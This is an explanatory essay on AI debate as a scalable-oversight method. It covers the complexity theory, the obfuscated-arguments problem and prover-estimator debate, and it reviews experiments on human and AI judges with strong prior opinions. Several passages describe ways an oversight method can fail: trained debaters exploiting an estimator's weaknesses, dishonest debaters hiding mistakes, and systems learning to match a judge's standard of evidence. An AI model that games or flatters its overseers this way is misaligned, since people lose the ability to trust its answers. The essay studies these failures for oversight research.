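| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 up to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 up to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and the claimant loses. The judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up and that one number wasn't prime. If a total is wrong and the counts for its two halves add up to it, at least one of those counts must also be wrong, so the challenger always has a wrong count to pick. If the claimant had said six and counted correctly throughout, there would have been no wrong count to pick. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a trillion takes about 40 rounds.

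### Why a limited judge can decide hard questions

Computer scientists classify questions by the resources needed to answer them. Suppose the judge's time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. Adding a critic lets the judge decide whether any proposal survives every objection. Further rounds add replies to the objections, objections to the replies, and so on.

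If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with limited memory but unlimited time. One example is who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching Go. A novice can't tell who is winning halfway through, but can watch two perfect players finish and count the score. Fully explaining the result would require an enormous tree of possible games, but the novice needs to see only one because both players chose their best move at every turn.

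The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a single mistake. For a calculation with about a million simple logical steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to find the disputed step and three to check it.

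All these results assume optimal play. Both debaters must find the best possible statement every time, however much computation it takes, and the judge must get the last step right. Training must also produce debaters that play this way. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only", since no real system can do all this.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the challenger always knew which half was wrong. Suppose instead that the claimant says a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both systems can quickly test the number and see that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The claimant divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. The challenger knows that one of these ten statements is false, but not which.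 It has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly, and a correct guess only leads to ten smaller ranges. The chance of guessing correctly for six rounds in a row is one in a million.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 after seeing people run into it in debates about physics. The judge can't just believe a challenger who insists there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a long, correct argument.

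One solution is to make the claimant write out its whole argument in steps a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) proved that an honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, an argument that is short for an AI may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

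*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the challenger no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one of these claims and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. At the end, the judge checks a single claim directly. The prover gains if it bet in the right direction, with larger rewards in later rounds, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

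In the factoring example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, while giving no chance that all ten are free of factors. Suppose the prover picks a range and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the range has no factor, and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it does, and the prover loses 0.9. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So the prover gains nothing from a mistake it can't find either. If it could find the mistake, an estimator of similar ability should be able to as well. The estimator may need more computation than the prover, and the proven upper limit on how much more rises steeply with the number of smaller claims. This limit includes a factor of 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

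An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities can't overturn the conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the claim failed, so the argument is fairly stable. A thousand-step proof is unstable if an error in any one step would make it fail. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

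In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes admired the mathematics but objected that the method doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. The difficulty in those examples was telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and under the new rules a prover can lose with either. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes the method useful only if most true answers have stable arguments, and nobody knows whether they do.

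Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found simpler rules that work for the same problems. The challenger can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the claimant says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so a random pick among them finds a false claim about a quarter of the time. If the argument has five such levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the lie. About 3,000 debates would expose it 95% of the time, whereas checking everything would take nearly 10 billion judgments.

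Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking people questions.

Training may still fail to find the best strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two language models under prover-estimator rules on questions about long texts. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped producing informative debates. Each had only about a billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems.

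### Where the judge's prior enters

The judge's prior made no difference in the debate about primes. Even a judge who was 99.9% sure that there were seven primes up to 16 would have had to give up that belief on seeing that 15 is 3 × 5. Theorists usually assume that every debate can end this way. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the standard model, in which a person is a source of answers to small questions and any prior the person has is hidden in those answers.

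But suppose two systems debate whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They narrow the dispute to one fact, which the judge finds to be true and which is a hundred times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. This fact would raise the probability of catastrophe to only 10.7% for a judge with the skeptic's prior, but to 96.2% for a judge with the concerned researcher's prior. The two judges would give opposite verdicts despite interpreting the fact in the same way. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point of a probabilistic argument, which would discourage exaggeration, but the judge would still need a prior.

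Priors can also affect how people judge the last claim. People tend to accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues worried that a system might open with a falsehood the judge already believed, and that its opponent's reply might rest on premises the judge rejected. They suggested using several judges, selecting people less prone to the bias, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary judges are good enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors.

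Asking more people can cancel out random errors but not errors that everyone shares. UK AISI therefore proposes letting the challenger overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%. The claimant can then win only with an argument that would hold even if any 1% of the judge's answers were wrong. But trained debaters may steer toward strange questions, and a judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of those. One reader asked how anyone could measure the error rate when nobody knows the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison.

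Even a few wrong verdicts may do a lot of damage during training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that must learn the truth from the judge's verdicts. In some cases, if debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, they make a number proportional to d × k when the judge gets k verdicts wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes over the long run. Lechner and colleagues also found cases in which competing debaters can't learn the truth at all, but cooperating ones can after a few mistakes.

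### When there is no fact left to check

The honest debater can win only if the judge reads the last step the same way they do. Suppose the debate about catastrophe narrows to whether a long theoretical argument should count for more than a record of failed predictions of doom. The skeptics and concerned researchers in the 2023 project reached roughly this point. The judge can't look up the answer and can only apply their own standard of evidence, so the system whose answer fits that standard wins.

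Over many such debates, the systems would learn to predict the judge's standard. They would learn to give low estimates of the risk to a skeptic and high ones to a concerned researcher, and they could do this without misstating any facts. If the judge's standard were mistaken, a system that honestly rejected it would lose the debate.

When two people with different standards argue on their own behalf, each has to persuade someone who holds the other standard, so neither can win just by appealing to their own. They would know they were stuck, and could suspend judgment, bargain or look for a question they can settle. AI debaters have to persuade only the judge, who will reach a verdict anyway. Someone who saw only the verdict couldn't tell whether it rested on a fact or on the judge's own standard.

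This could happen often in AI safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the field involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They add that existing debate methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, if 66 papers relied on the same faulty survey, their agreement would mean little, and two people could disagree about how far to discount it.

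Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after different statements in the debate. If that opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working. A steady opinion is harder to interpret, because the judge may have been convinced or may never have been open to persuasion.

Their proposal to reward justified admissions of ignorance is more promising. A system could argue that the answer depends on how much weight theory deserves, give a separate estimate for each standard, and win unless its opponent showed that the question had a clearer answer. The judge would have to be strict, since debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won. The judge would also have to accept that their standard was open to dispute, which people with the strongest opinions may be least willing to do.

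## Does AI debate work when the judge starts with a strong opinion?

Most experiments on AI debate in 2023 and 2024 used reading questions about passages that only the debaters could see, so the judges had no stake in the answers. Debate usually helped those judges more than a single AI adviser did. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage weakened when judges could read the passage themselves.

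### Can debate correct a mistaken judge?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited as judges 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 COVID skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges had to say whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds while the judge asked questions. In the others, which researchers call consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

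| Judges and format | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Mainstream, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| COVID skeptics, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| COVID skeptics, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage over the single adviser was much larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for COVID skeptics (5 points, which could be chance), but this is because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate. It corrected as many of their mistakes as debate did but talked them out of right answers nearly three times as often, so the second debater helped these judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers.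 When a mainstream judge was initially right and the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge gave in about 60% of the time.

Debate helped less when judges began confident in a wrong answer. Of those who were at least 70% confident, a third changed their minds after a debate and 42% did after hearing from the single adviser, although this difference could also be due to chance.

The comparison has a serious flaw. Rahman and colleagues ran the adviser sessions first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debate sessions because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had better and more practised judges, which may explain some of debate's advantage. The debaters could also cite web pages, and the researchers had found good sources for the truth much more easily than for the falsehoods. The COVID skeptics started out almost as accurate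 as the mainstream judges, so their general opinions barely hurt their accuracy on these claims.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote questions on which a mistaken general opinion would do more harm. They chose ten scientific and technical topics and first asked people a general question about each, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half the judges in each condition answered the general question wrong. The judges then chose between two specific statements, one of which fitted the mistaken opinion. For supersonic aircraft, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it only paid for research and then gave up. The judges chose again after reading a debate about the statements between two copies of Claude Opus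 4.5.

Among 92 judges, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) before the debate to 53 (57.6%) afterwards. A rise this large would be unlikely if debate made no difference (p = .028). Nineteen judges corrected a mistake and four abandoned a right answer. Of 80 other judges who heard a single adviser, 16 corrected a mistake and 18 abandoned a right answer. Yet their average confidence rose by 16 points out of 100, compared with 10 after a debate.

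The debates must have given the judges some useful information, because the judges abandoned only four of their 38 right answers. If the debates had merely confused them into guessing, they would have abandoned about 19. The two kinds of reversal need to be considered separately because 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, and the judges started below 50%, so guessing would also have raised their score.

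Most of the improvement came from the 45 judges whose general opinion was wrong. Their accuracy on the specific questions rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Of the 36 who had started with the wrong specific answer, 23 still had it after the debate. Neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transfers, but the p-value for doing better than chance was 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests. The result neither establishes transfer nor rules it out, because the plausible range for the judges'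 accuracy runs from 49% to 67%. The argument for transfer rests on the similarity between 58.4% and the 57.6% that judges scored on the question they had just read a debate about. With groups this small, the true figures could easily differ by more than 10 points.

### What if the judge already trusts the AI?

In both studies the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge gained nothing by trusting it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the 2023 and 2024 experiments that favoured debate had the same feature. Recchia and colleagues think a more realistic judge will know that the AI is usually right and will therefore start with a strong opinion.

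In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of an AI. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Everyone knew that the AI was right most of the time, and it was right on three of the four. All of them could question it before giving a final answer. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which is roughly a debate with one round. These people were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be chance. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%.

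Reading both arguments did make people defer less to the AI. A conversation with the AI multiplied the typical person's odds on its preferred answer by about 5 if they had not read the arguments, and by about 3 if they had. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance, and each person faced only one such question, so the finding needs to be replicated.

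The choice of adviser can explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and the COVID-19 study. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for the falsehood. If judges responded in the same way to an adviser that was right three times out of four, their accuracy would be

0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

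This is slightly better than the 70% they achieved after debates. On these figures, debate beats a single adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. Judges who knew the adviser was reliable would probably defer to it more, which would raise their average accuracy further but also make them more likely to accept its wrong answers. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a safety method, because people need oversight most when the AI is wrong.

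Giving judges more time doesn't necessarily help. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 people an AI's answers to 48 questions, of which about 75% were again correct, and asked them to research each answer they saw online for about 20 minutes. The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed one.

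### What if the judge is another AI?

Training an AI system by debate could require far more verdicts than people have time to give, so developers may use weaker AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues told several models to judge debates starting from either the right or the wrong general opinion. Debate tended to reinforce whichever opinion Claude Sonnet 4 was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right opinion and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. These shifts are small enough to be chance, but larger shifts appeared when the model answered a different question on the same topic. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with the wrong opinion rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

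An opinion in a model's instructions is quite different from a person's conviction. Each model was told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and models may have balanced those demands differently. This may partly explain why Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. They instructed GPT-4o to imitate their human judges, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans. GPT-4o may have been able to answer many of the questions correctly without the debates, and a description of someone's views on masks may not have been enough to change those answers.

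Elasky and colleagues better explain when debate helps an AI judge. Using programming problems and logic puzzles, they compared debate with an adviser that argued for its own answer instead of one the researchers had assigned. This is close to the comparison Recchia and colleagues wanted, though without human judges. Adding a critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on debate.

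Questions of value are harder still. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the army would probably use for mass destruction. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different debaters on each side. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favored the same answer. A judge who tossed a coin for each verdict would score about 58%, because one side usually gets more than half the tosses.

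Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs largely decided these debates. That is plausible, but they didn't record what the judge would have answered before each debate, and some answers may have been easier to defend. The same uncertainty affects their main finding, that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had given before the experiment. They take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But if the judge had picked up the same opinions in training as the debaters, it would have favoured those answers no matter who argued for them.

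Speaking order also affected the verdicts. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing of models. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said in that round, and the first had no chance to reply to the second's final argument. In the 2026 study, the debaters wrote each round's arguments at the same time, which removes this advantage.

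### How strong were these opinions?

The 2026 study used topics that most people know little about, and its 92 judges rated their initial confidence at 58 out of 100 on average. Even a judge who is 80% sure of a wrong answer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 4 to reach even odds. The AI risk skeptic with a credence of 0.12% would need a ratio of about 830. The COVID-19 study comes closer to a clash between worldviews, but its judges disagreed about claims that scientific papers had already settled.

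Because the factual questions had known answers, the researchers could tell which changes of mind were improvements. Most disputes between people with radically different priors don't have known answers. If a debate moved the AI risk skeptic from 0.12% to 5%, nobody could tell whether the skeptic had learned something or had only been persuaded by the debater's skill. Only one of these studies used questions without agreed answers, and its judge was an AI that rarely changed sides. None of these studies shows that debate can help a human judge whose opinion rests on a different standard of evidence.

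### Running a debate for an opinionated judge

The evidence most clearly supports recording the judge's opinion before the debate. Without that record, Carro and colleagues would have known only that 53 of 92 judges ended up right, which looks like guessing. Hiding the record from the debaters also seems sensible, though this is an inference. In the 2025 study, models asked to choose a side often switched to the one the judge seemed likely to prefer, based on a description of the judge. But Rahman and colleagues' AI judges were no less accurate when the debaters knew the judges' supposed views.

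Researchers should also count reversals in each direction, since they can cancel out in the overall accuracy. With the single adviser in the 2026 study, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but more than 40% of the judges changed their answers.

When a question has no known answer, nobody can tell which reversals are good and which are bad. Two substitutes seem reasonable, although none of these studies tested them. One is to mix in questions with known answers and see how the judge does on those. The other is to show the same debate to two judges with opposite opinions and see whether it brings them closer, which should be measured in odds instead of percentage points. If the ratio between their odds grows, they are reading the debate differently, and someone should find out why before using either verdict.

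Letting judges abstain would probably make their verdicts more reliable. Carro and colleagues' judges always had to choose an answer, but the researchers also calculated accuracy without the less confident choices. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among judges whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the minimum to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts. Rahman and colleagues' judges were also overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Developers would therefore need to use judges' past accuracy to decide how much confidence to require.

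A confidence bar doesn't help with the most opinionated judges, because they would rarely fall below it. If a judge was 99% sure before the debate and is 99% sure afterwards, developers learn almost nothing about the debate from the verdict. They could treat it as an abstention, at least when they use verdicts to train the debaters. This suggestion is also an inference, and its drawback is that a judge who was right from the start would count as abstaining too.

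The rules should specify in advance when the debate ends. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and that further rebuttals didn't measurably change the judge's accuracy. Their tasks had checkable answers and AI judges, so a person weighing a long argument might need more rounds. Still, given their finding, anyone who wants to extend a debate should explain what another round would add.

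If the judge abstains at that point, a second judge could take over. Carro and colleagues' results suggest keeping the judges apart. The researchers took individual verdicts that the judges had given before any discussion with each other, later combined them into groups of three, and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In one of the experiments, the judges then discussed the debate with each other, and their accuracy stayed at about 62% while their confidence rose by 5 points.

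A complete rule might allow each side one statement and one reply. If the judge then abstained, the question would go to a second judge with the opposite prior, and if the two judges disagreed, it would go to an experiment. Nobody in these studies tried this sequence. If no experiment could settle the question in time, the rule would also have to let the debate end without a verdict, and developers would have to leave that debate out of the training data.
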